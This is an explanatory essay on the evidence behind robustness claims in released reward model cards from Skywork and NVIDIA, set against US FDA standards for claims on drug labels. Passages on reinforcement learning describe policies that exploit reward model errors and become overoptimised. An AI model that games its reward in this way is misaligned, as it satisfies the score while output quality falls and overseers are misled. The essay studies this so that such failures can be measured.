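# Evidence for robustness claims in reward model documentation

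## Reward models, model cards and drug labels

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores or ranks responses to a prompt. Its output is used in place of a person's judgement of the response, or of a check that the response is correct. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models to train those systems and to choose among their outputs, because a training run produces more responses than people could grade.

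The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

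Many developers also release their reward models. A release normally comes with a model card, which describes the model's use, training, evaluation and limits, and developers often call the model robust or reliable in the card. Strictly defined, a robustness claim is a statement that a reward model remains accurate when inputs or conditions change in a specified way. Machine learning has no settled rule for the evidence such a claim needs. US law has one for claims on prescription drug labels, so these labels are a useful comparison for model cards.

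### From two scores to a probability

A typical reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Skywork, which develops openly released reward models, gives an example using two of its models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and one with 27 billion. The prompt is a school math problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits the apples equally among herself and her two siblings. Both responses calculate that she has 9 apples to split. One divides by three people and answers 3 each, while the other leaves Jane out, divides by two, and answers 4 each.

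| Reward model | Score, correct response | Score, wrong response | Difference | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.6875 | −9.1875 | 22.875 | 0.9999999999 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.5625 | −8.5 | 9.0625 | 0.99988 |

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p1 / (p1 + p2). If the strengths are written as exponentials of scores, p = e^r, the expression simplifies to

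P = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, as Lambert points out. A raw score therefore doesn't measure quality on its own, and the same correct answer can get 13.69 from one model and 0.56 from the other without any disagreement between them.

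The 8-billion-parameter model's scores imply that a person would pick the wrong apple answer about once in 8.6 billion comparisons, but human annotators make mistakes far more often than that. The formula gives the probability implied by the scores, and testing whether people choose at that rate requires data on their choices.

Training uses the same formula to fit the reward model's scores to the annotators' choices. For each pair, it adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected), where "chosen" is the response the annotators picked. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss doesn't take into account why annotators chose a response. If they tend to pick longer answers, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring answers by their length, and no one can detect this mistake from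 the training data alone.

### Scalar, generative and process reward models

The Skywork models are scalar reward models, which are language models whose next-word prediction layer has been replaced with a small layer that outputs a single number. A generative reward model instead writes an assessment, and the developer's software extracts a score or a verdict from the text. The simplest version is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare two answers, known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) adds a semi-scalar type that gives both a critique and a number. A few reward models are by-products of another training method, direct preference optimisation. Their score comes from how much training on preference pairs has raised the probability that the language model gives to a response.

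Whether generative or scalar reward models work better depends on the test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same language model in some reasoning tasks, especially when selecting the best of several answers. But Lambert reports that generative models tend to lag behind on reward model benchmarks. They also take longer per response, though they produce a written critique that a person can inspect.

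A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the final answer. A model that gives one verdict on the whole response is usually called an outcome reward model, although Lambert notes that authors use that name in several ways. In the three steps of the wrong apple answer, the subtraction and addition are right and the division is wrong, so a good process reward model would give the first two steps high scores and the last a low one. Either kind of model can be scalar or generative, so *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, treats the format of the reward and its granularity as separate dimensions.

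A reader of a model card would want to know how step scores are combined into one figure and what each score measures. Suppose the three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With a pass mark of 0.5, the wrong answer is accepted if the scores are averaged (0.63) and rejected if the minimum is used (0.1). Some developers train on labels for whether a step is correct, others on estimates of how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer. Liu and colleagues observe that these can differ, because a logically sound step does not always raise the chance of finishing correctly.

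### What an error costs in use

Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model, called the policy, or to select among its outputs. The amount of harm a wrong score causes depends on how the developer uses it.

Reward model errors do the least harm when the developer uses the model to score finished outputs, for example to grade a batch of answers or filter a dataset, because each error affects one item. If the model misjudges 5 responses in 100, roughly 5 grades in 100 are wrong, so an average error rate describes the harm fairly well.

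Best-of-N selection means drawing N responses from the policy and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the one with 0.7. Scoring a mediocre response too low therefore does no harm, but a bad response scored far too high gets selected. If 1 in 100 of a policy's responses has a flaw that the reward model always ranks first, a user who gets a single response sees the flaw 1% of the time. With the same reward model and the same average error rate, this rises to about 15% at N = 16 and 63% at N = 100.

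Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. A developer who finds a fault in the reward model can return to the old policy under best-of-N by switching off the selection, but after reinforcement learning the fault has already shaped the policy's parameters. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original policy, which limits the damage without correcting the scores.

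A reward model that works well in one use therefore may not work well in another. Liu and colleagues found that process reward models often do better than outcome reward models at selecting answers to multi-step problems when reliable step scores are available. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because outcome scores can work better and policies can severely exploit noisy step scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *REWARDBENCH 2* that reinforcement learning could give much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not a safe choice for every policy.

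### Accuracy and robustness

A reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the labels on a fixed test set. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the correct response the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and is scored differently.

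A reward model's accuracy depends on the test set. The same models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. An overall score can also hide large differences between categories. One reward model with 27 billion parameters had the second-highest overall score in the 2025 results, 76.7%, but it scored 95.8% on safety and 37.2% on following precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter.

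Robustness is how well a reward model's performance holds up when the test items change. A perturbation is a controlled change to a prompt or response, such as a paraphrase, that should not change the correct ranking. For example, the answer to the apple problem is still 3 if the problem contains a typing error. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark accuracy conceals such weaknesses, because a reward model can do well on clean data but falter on typing errors, irrelevant details or an unfamiliar format. They also measure drops in the preference probability for the correct response, which accuracy can miss. If a perturbation lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.55, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly and its accuracy stays the same, but the correct response has lost almost all of its lead.

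To count as robust here, a reward model's judgements must be right and stay right when the input changes slightly. Stability alone is not enough, because a reward model that always gave the higher score to the longer response would rank most pairs the same way before and after a typing error, and would be wrong about the same pairs each time.

The distinction matters most when the scores train a policy, because the policy's responses change during training, while a test set stays fixed. Each score can be treated as the true quality of a response plus an error, so selecting for high scores favours overrated responses as well as good ones. For example, a response of quality 4 that the reward model overrates by 2 points beats an accurately scored response of quality 5. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and each round makes the winning type of response more common. This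 requires no intent to deceive, since the optimisation algorithm does not distinguish between points gained through error and through quality.

Training also moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's own training data, where its scores are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially scalar ones, get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning shifts. Enough training against the scores leads to overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while the true quality of the outputs falls. A reward model's high accuracy on responses that other models wrote last year is therefore weak evidence that it will accurately score the responses a policy produces after a month of training against it.

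### The model card and the drug label

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, as a one- or two-page record to accompany a released model. The nine sections of their template are model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Borrowing from warning labels on food and toys, they asked for out-of-scope uses under intended use, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". They wanted results for separate groups and conditions, with confidence intervals where possible, and cited medicine, where trials with only male participants had led to overdosing in women. They wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)",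 and they thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They suggested third-party audits as one complement.

The main part of a US prescription drug label is the Prescribing Information, a document for doctors and pharmacists. It has up to 17 numbered sections, including the drug's approved uses, dosage, known adverse reactions and clinical studies, and the situations in which nobody should take it. The drug company drafts the text and submits it with its data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, the agency's doctors, statisticians and other specialists then review the draft, usually over several rounds, and the agency does not approve the drug if it and the company cannot agree on the wording. FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources* says the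 finished text reflects the agency's finding on safety and effectiveness "under the labeled conditions of use". The governing regulation, eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, forbids a promotional tone and any claim, even an implied one, that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, a legal standard based on adequate and well-controlled studies. The company must also revise the label when new information makes it inaccurate.

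Model cards and drug labels both describe what a product is for, how well it performed and where it should not be used, and the maker writes the first draft of each. But a drug company may claim on the label only what it has shown to a regulator, while a developer may call a reward model robust in its model card based on three benchmark scores, or none. If model cards had a similar rule, what evidence would a developer have to show before calling a reward model robust?

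## What released reward models claim and what they show

Developers already publish some evidence with their reward models, and the simplest way to judge it is to read each release document statement by statement. Each statement that bears on quality is a claim, evidence for a claim, an evaluation condition (a detail someone would need to repeat the test), a validity limit, or a known failure mode. The documents examined here date from 2024 to 2026. They come from Skywork, whose models and their derivatives held most of the top places on the original RewardBench, and from NVIDIA.

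### Skywork's 2024 card

The card for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the smaller of the two models in the apple example, contains two claims about quality. Skywork writes that its models "excel at handling preferences in complex scenarios", including difficult pairs, in domains such as mathematics, coding and safety. It also states that the smaller model ranked first among 8-billion-parameter models on the RewardBench leaderboard as of October 2024.

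The evidence for both claims is one row of scores: 93.1 overall, 94.7 on chat, 88.4 on hard chat, 92.7 on safety and 96.7 on reasoning. The ranking claim has a date and is easy to check, but the lead is tiny. In the same table, a rival model of the same size also scores 93.1, and a third model scores 92.9. If a model gets a share p of n test items right, the 95% sampling error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). RewardBench has 2,985 items, so the error for a score of 93.1 is about 0.9 points. This is approximate because the overall score averages four categories, but a lead of 0.2 points or less is too small to show which of the three models is best. Skywork doesn't report error bars.

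The claim about complex scenarios is much harder to test because Skywork does not define a complex scenario. The closest evidence is the model's score in the hard chat category, which is its lowest.

Skywork explains its training data unusually well. It names every source of its roughly 80,000 preference pairs, describes how it chose among them, and links to the pairs it removed because they overlapped with RewardBench. It also reports that one selection method improved "Safety" while largely preserving "Chat", "Chat Hard" and "Reasoning". These are RewardBench's four categories, so Skywork seems to have watched its RewardBench scores while choosing its training data. That weakens the scores as evidence, because a model tends to score higher on a test that guided its design than on a new one, even if no test item enters the training data.

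Language models use an operation called attention to relate the parts of their input to each other, and several programs can compute it. In the card's most useful warning, Skywork says the default program may have bugs that "could significantly degrade performance" in the 27-billion-parameter model, and names two alternatives. This is both an evaluation condition and a known failure mode. Skywork doesn't say by how many points the default lowers performance, so a user who has already scored a dataset with it can't tell whether to start again. The card does include example code with its expected scores, and a user who gets very different scores for the apple problem will know that something is wrong with the installation.

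In a disclaimer at the end of the card, Skywork asks users not to deploy the model in internet services without security reviews, warns of "unpredictable risks and issues", and refuses responsibility for problems that arise if someone misleads or misuses the model. A reward model that prefers a polished wrong answer has been misled in this sense, but Skywork doesn't say which types of input mislead the model. It also sets no limit on language or input length, so the disclaimer doesn't help users avoid errors.

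### What Skywork later found about the same model

Skywork published much stronger evidence about this model a year later, in a report on its successors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on seven benchmarks. One of these, RM-Bench, pairs responses that differ in small but important ways, such as a few changed words that introduce a factual error, and varies their style separately. Both responses have a similar style at the normal level, while the worse response has the more polished style at the hard level.

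The 8-billion-parameter model from the 2024 card scored 74.2% at the normal level and 49.3% at the hard level, where guessing would give 50%. The 27-billion-parameter version, which then ranked first overall on the RewardBench leaderboard, scored 42.1% at the hard level, so it chose the worse response more often than the better one. Neither model excels at these difficult pairs. RM-Bench was new in 2024, so its omission from the card at release is understandable. But the card still gives the October 2024 ranking and uses the word "excel", without mentioning the later results.

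Liu and colleagues at Skywork report that when scores on RewardBench, the benchmark behind that ranking, rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. They advise against judging a reward model by one benchmark. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data, so a high rank there often meant outscoring closely related models.

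The report also includes a test that the 2024 card lacks. Liu and colleagues used several reward models to train two policies by reinforcement learning, then averaged each policy's scores on four chat benchmarks:

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 model, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
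| 2024 model, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 model, 4 billion parameters | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 model, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Training with the smaller 2024 model raised the Qwen policy's score by 5.9 points but lowered the Llama policy's by 1.6. A developer who chose this reward model for its leaderboard rank could therefore have made a policy worse. The evidence for the drop is weak, since the report gives only one result for each pairing of reward model and policy, with no error bars or repeated runs. The much larger gains from the V2 models are more convincing, although Skywork took the training prompts from its own pool of preference data, which may favour reward models trained on that pool.

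### Claims about the V2 models

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' main claims are that the models achieve the best results on seven benchmarks and resist stylistic biases.

The scores support the first claim for the main 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama, which beats every earlier open reward model in the report on all seven benchmarks. It scores 96.4 on RewardBench against 95.1 for the best earlier model, and 92.8 on RM-Bench against 83.9. Not all of the smaller models beat every earlier model. The smallest scores 61.3 on RewardBench 2, where an earlier model with 70 billion parameters scores 76.5.

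The wording of the style claim is broader than the results allow. Liu and colleagues write that the V2 models beat all baselines at every level of RM-Bench and have much smaller differences between levels. In their own table, only two of the eight do both:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 20 billion (earlier model) | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 16.6 |
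| V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| V2, 8 billion, built on Qwen3 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| V2, 8 billion, built on Llama | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| V2, 8 billion, built on Llama, extra data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The smallest V2 model loses more than twice as many points between the easy and hard levels as InternLM2. Someone who read the claim and downloaded this model because it is cheap to run would get a reward model easily swayed by style. The text around the table also mistakenly gives an earlier 70-billion-parameter model a gap of 36 points between normal and hard, when the table's figures of 80.0 and 54.0 differ by 26. Readers can find such problems only because Liu and colleagues published the scores for each model and level, which many developers don't do.

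Liu and colleagues report a second perturbation test in an appendix. They removed personal details from preference pairs, or replaced them with neutral placeholders, and the reward models still ranked at least 99.46% of pairs correctly. They conclude that the models don't rely on personal details. However, the pairs came from the same dataset they drew their training data from, so the models may have seen the original pairs during training, and the near-perfect accuracy could come partly from memory.

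The report has no error bars on its benchmark scores. However, in an experiment on annotation, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three similar subsets of data, and the models' average scores differed by up to 0.6 points. A difference of this size between two models in the report could therefore come from the choice of training examples alone.

Skywork also checked its models against human judgements. The main 8-billion-parameter model agreed with them 81.2% of the time on an internal test set, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Skywork doesn't give the size of the test set, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the data.

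The report is more open about weaknesses than the 2024 card. Liu and colleagues report that nearly every V2 model kept improving in best-of-N selection as N grew, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model did not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also report that the language models they used as annotators, with their verdicts combined, beat their best reward model on two benchmarks of objective correctness. In their limitations section, they warn that one reward model may not capture conflicting human preferences and that their annotation rules may miss minority preferences.

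Readers have to infer other limits from the training data. Over 95% of the preference pairs are in English, about 4% involve creative writing, and the maximum training length was 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The report does not break down accuracy by language or input length. A developer who wants to score German stories can therefore tell that the model was trained on few of them, but not how much less accurate its scores will be.

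### NVIDIA's 2025 card

NVIDIA uses a more structured template. The card for its *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025) describes a generative reward model that judges whether a response meets a principle chosen by the user, such as correctness. The reward is the difference between the model's raw scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The central claim is that on 24 September 2025 the model was the top generative reward model on two benchmarks, with 81.4% on JudgeBench and 86.2% on RM-Bench. This is a good claim because the date and the restriction to generative models make it clear what would count against it. Further down the card, NVIDIA drops the restriction and describes the model as top-performing on JudgeBench. The tables in Skywork's V2 report contradict this broader claim. They list JudgeBench scores of 83.4% for one of Skywork's scalar reward models and 86.2% for OpenAI's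 o3-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model. A reader of NVIDIA's card would not see these higher scores, because its comparison tables contain only generative reward models.

NVIDIA gives no error bars, but it gives the size of each benchmark, so readers can estimate the sampling error. JudgeBench has 350 prompts, which makes the error on the 81.4% score about 4.1 points. The next model in the table is 6.3 points behind. On RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts, the lead over the next model is 1.3 points and the error is up to about 1.9. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more precise, since they all judged the same prompts, but the card doesn't include the data for that. The scores by subject are even less certain. NVIDIA's coding scores on JudgeBench are all multiples of 1/42, which implies 42 coding pairs, so one changed judgment would move the 90.5% score by 2.4 points.

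The RM-Bench results serve as a perturbation test for style. NVIDIA reports both the model's easy-level score (88.9%) and its hard-level score (83.4%), so readers can see that a misleading style lowers the model's score by 5.5 points.

The card also lists the versions of two libraries and the graphics processor on which NVIDIA tested the example code, but it leaves out the principle used in the benchmark runs. A response can satisfy "correctness" and fail "brevity", so someone who repeats the test with another principle may get a different score.

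NVIDIA discloses that the model's training conversations had at most 8,000 tokens, although the model accepts inputs of up to 128,000. Many developers would leave out the training limit. Because NVIDIA includes it, users can see that they should be careful with longer inputs, for which the card has no accuracy figures.

The card contains no policy training results. NVIDIA publishes such results for a policy from the same research paper, including a score of 55.6% on the chat benchmark Arena Hard V2, but they appear on the card for NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-RLBFF* (2025), where a developer choosing a reward model has little reason to look.

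NVIDIA often links to separate sub-cards for risks and limits. The sub-card for an older reward model, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, clearly states that the model was trained on English preference data and "has not been tested on ...". The same sub-card answers "Yes" to whether the model met prescribed quality standards, without naming any. It also includes a warning that would apply to any reward model, that scores may be biased or incorrect depending on the prompt and the user's preferences.

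### NVIDIA's 2026 releases

In March 2026 NVIDIA released *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026), a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. The copy of its model card on the hosting service FriendliAI shows no benchmark scores and refers readers to a technical report marked "coming soon". The card gives a maximum input of 128,000 tokens, though its example command sets a limit of 40,000. Unlike the 2025 card, it has no statement about training length.

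The card names Nemotron 3 Super as the policy that NVIDIA trained with this reward model. This is useful because a reward model may not suit a policy from another model family. The information would be more useful if the card also reported how much the policy improved.

A larger reward model followed in June 2026, built on an early version of Nemotron 3 Ultra and used to train that model. Its card (NVIDIA, 2026), which FriendliAI also reproduces, lists ten supported languages and a maximum input of one million tokens. FriendliAI's copy describes the evaluation data only as "high-quality standard benchmarks and test suites relevant to reward modeling", and it names no benchmarks and gives no scores. It therefore gives no evidence on whether the model judges Hindi as well as English, or million-token inputs as well as short ones.

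In both 2026 cards, NVIDIA advises developers to run additional tests with data from their own use case. The advice is sensible, but developers also need to know what NVIDIA tested so they can focus on what it did not test.

NVIDIA is more candid in its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where it writes that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during training, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. It adds that generative reward models that reason before they judge reduce the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA built the larger reward model in response. A robustness claim should address this kind of failure. But the passage doesn't describe the failures, so a user of an earlier model can't check for them. The warning is also missing from the copies of the two cards, where someone downloading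 a reward model would be most likely to see it.

The technical report also contains a practice that reward model cards could adopt. Under a table of language model scores on reasoning benchmarks, NVIDIA notes that it treats differences within one point as noise. By that standard, Skywork's first-place lead among 8-billion-parameter models in 2024 would have counted as noise.

### What the documents disclose and omit

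The table covers what each document contains. For the two 2026 cards, it covers the copies on FriendliAI.

| | Skywork, v0.2 card, 2024 | Liu and colleagues, V2 report, 2025 | NVIDIA, GenRM-Principle card, 2025 | NVIDIA, GenRM-2603 and Ultra GenRM cards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | One benchmark | Seven benchmarks | Two benchmarks | None shown |
| Error bars | None | None | None, but test sizes given | None shown |
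| Perturbation tests | None | Style; personal details | Style | None shown |
| Policy training results | None | Two policies | None | Policies named, no results |
| Validity limits | None on language or length | Conflicting and minority preferences; language mix and length of training data | Length of training data | Supported languages, maximum input |
| Failure cases | One software setting | Best-of-N on one task; objective correctness | None | None shown |
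| Outside checks | Public leaderboard, using scores Skywork produced with the official script | None described | None described | None shown |

The V2 report is the longest document and discloses the most, partly because a research paper has room for appendices and reviewers who ask for them. But it gives no error bars, and no outside group has confirmed its results. Style is the only perturbation that more than one document covers. None of the documents reports how paraphrases or typing errors affect the rankings, although both are common in real prompts.

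### Model cards in general

Reward model cards share many of these gaps with other model cards. Liang and colleagues conducted an early large survey of 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) followed that survey's approach and examined 100 cards from the same site more closely. They recorded whether each card covered each of eleven topics in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out.

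More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered uses outside the model's scope, but the study found that safety evaluation and limitations seldom got more than a brief mention. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone, so someone comparing the limitations of several reward models would have to search all of each card.

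These figures measure only whether a topic appears, not whether the evidence supports a claim. Skywork's 2024 card would count as covering evaluation metrics because it has a full table of scores. Mamirov and colleagues propose a scoring system that gives 2 points out of 100 for adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause errors. A developer could therefore score well without publishing anything about how the model behaves when its inputs change.

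Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) address robustness more directly in a smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited*. They compared ten cards with requirements drawn from AI ethics guidelines. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from popular models on Hugging Face. All ten had information about data, training or results. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, even though the original template by Mitchell and colleagues has a section for them. Only one described measures to make the model more robust. Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage, and the sample included speech and image models, but researchers had singled out half the cards as good examples.

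## How a drug label claim is earned

A company that wants the US label for its new heart attack drug to state that the drug reduces deaths in people who have had a heart attack needs substantial evidence for that claim. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, quotes the statute, which defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect under the conditions of use in the label. The evidence therefore has to match the label's wording. A trial that counts deaths in the first year after a heart attack supports a claim about that year, but doesn't show what happens after five years.

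### The study

A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered without it. Some patients feel better because someone is treating them, which is the placebo effect, and a doctor who knows which patients got the drug may judge their progress more generously. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) lists seven features that help a study separate the drug's effect from these influences.

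| Feature | In the heart drug trial |
|---|---|
| Stated objective and methods of analysis | The protocol, a plan written before the trial, says that the company will compare deaths within one year |
| Valid control | Half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, and all of them get the usual care |
| Patients who have the condition | Doctors confirm each heart attack with blood tests |
| Assignment that limits bias | A computer assigns patients to the two groups at random |
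| Measures against bias during the trial | Neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug |
| Defined and reliable outcome | Death from any cause within one year |
| Adequate analysis | The report compares the groups and accounts for any early looks at the data |

The regulation lets a company describe its methods of analysis afterwards if it explains how it chose them. In its stricter 2026 draft, FDA expects the company to specify the main analysis in advance. Without such a plan, a company could measure many outcomes and report the best one. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of 20 independent outcomes.

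The regulation allows a drug to be compared with a placebo, another dose, no treatment, an existing drug, or past patients. If a new drug and an existing one give similar results, both may have worked or neither may have, so the company has to explain why the existing drug should have worked in that trial. Past patients may differ from current ones in ways nobody recorded, so FDA usually reserves this comparison for special cases, such as cancers with a high and predictable death rate. A study with no control can support a claim but can't be its only basis, and FDA does not consider isolated case reports. The agency can waive any of the criteria for a particular study.

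Suppose 400 of the 5,000 patients on placebo die within a year, and 300 of the 5,000 on the drug. The death rate falls from 8% to 6%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 3.0 points. In a trial one-tenth the size, the same death rates would give an interval from −1.2 to 5.2, so the drug might do nothing or even increase deaths. The FDA also has to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter to patients, since a very large trial can detect a trivial one. To approve the drug, the FDA must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks.

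### From the trial to the label

The claim goes in the label's Indications and Usage section. Under the labelling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the company must not suggest a use in any other section unless Indications and Usage lists it too. If a few patients in the heart trial also had fewer migraines, the company couldn't describe this in another section in a way that suggests using the drug for migraine. A statement that the drug works better than a rival needs substantial evidence of its own.

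The rules also require the company to state limits. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the company must state this in the Indications section. Where relevant, the dosage section must give the highest dose shown to be safe and effective, or the dose beyond which taking more adds no benefit. If doctors commonly use the drug for something that the evidence shows it doesn't treat, FDA can require the label to include a statement that evidence for this use is lacking.

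The trial itself appears in the Clinical Studies section. FDA's *Clinical Studies Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) says this section should usually include the adequate and well-controlled studies that show the drug works for its approved use. The section should also include such studies if their results suggest that the drug works differently in some groups, that it failed where doctors might have expected it to work, or that a different dose is better. It should usually leave out studies that aren't adequate and well-controlled, studies that imply an unapproved use, and comparisons with another drug that don't meet the standard for a comparative claim. A company may omit further studies that reach the same conclusion, but the ones it selects should not suggest a larger effect than all the data do together.

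FDA uses death rates of 8% and 6% in its example of how to report a result. The company should give the absolute difference of 2 points along with the relative reduction of 25%, because the relative figure alone sounds much more impressive. It should usually add a confidence interval and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the drug had no effect. If the main outcome combines several events, such as deaths and strokes, the label should generally show each one, since the drug may reduce one and increase another. If the trial had too few older patients to tell whether the drug works for them, the company should say so on the label.

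The guidance also lists words to avoid because they are vague or promotional:

| Wording to avoid | What FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Large, small | The actual size or amount |
| Potent | The size of the effect |
| Rapid | The change per unit of time |
| Well-designed | Specifics of the study design |
| Extensively studied | Specifics of the database |
| Highly significant | The confidence interval |

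A claim that two drugs are similarly effective also needs a numerical limit on how much less effective the new drug could be. A trial may show that a new drug keeps at least half the effect of an existing one, and FDA can accept this as evidence that the new drug works. But the agency would ordinarily consider a margin of 50% too large for a claim of similar effectiveness.

Companies need much less evidence to add a warning than to claim a benefit. They must revise the label as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a clinically significant hazard, even if nobody has definitely established the link. FDA can require a boxed warning for the most serious risks. The label must show the date of its latest revision, and a summary called Highlights must list major recent changes for at least a year. FDA introduced this summary in 2006, after finding that labels had become so long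 and complex that doctors struggled to find the most critical information (*Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug*, 2006).

### One trial or two

For decades FDA generally interpreted "substantial evidence" as two adequate and well-controlled trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, meaning other evidence that the drug works, such as trials of closely related drugs. In February 2026 FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. In June the agency issued the revised draft guidance, which deleted the 2019 draft's section heading on two trials and put the one-trial approach first.

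The draft describes two ways to rely on one trial. In the first, the company adds strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related adequate and well-controlled trials. For example, if FDA has already approved a cancer drug for patients whose earlier treatment failed, the trials behind that approval could support one new trial in untreated patients with the same cancer. In the second, the company runs a single "highly persuasive" trial and uses early-phase studies as the confirmatory evidence. FDA expects such a trial to include a broad range of patients, measure a meaningful outcome such as death or irreversible harm, have very little missing data, and show consistent results across important subgroups and other outcomes.

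A second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug will pass by chance. At the usual threshold, such a drug has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025) chance of passing two independent trials. FDA notes that the risk of a wrong approval also depends on the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drugs if each trial had a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

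| Share of tested drugs that work | Trials that must succeed | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One | 90 of 100 | 22.5 of 900 | 20% |
| 10% | Two | 81 of 100 | 0.6 of 900 | 0.7% |
| 50% | One | 450 of 500 | 12.5 of 500 | 2.7% |
| 50% | Two | 405 of 500 | 0.3 of 500 | 0.1% |

A second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rejects more of the drugs that work, and it takes time and money. Whether one trial is enough depends largely on the confirmatory evidence. If this evidence raises the chance that a drug works from 10% to 50%, a single trial is fairly safe. If it only makes the drug sound more plausible without raising that chance, about one in five drugs that pass will be useless. FDA says that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when the drug was unlikely to work.

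Makary and Prasad call the two-trial standard a "dogma" that no longer makes sense, according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026). They argue that researchers now understand drugs better, and that effects on biological markers and secondary outcomes can provide the reassurance that once came from a second trial. The draft guidance also includes an ethical argument that it would be hard to justify giving patients a placebo in another trial after a well-run one has shown a large fall in deaths.

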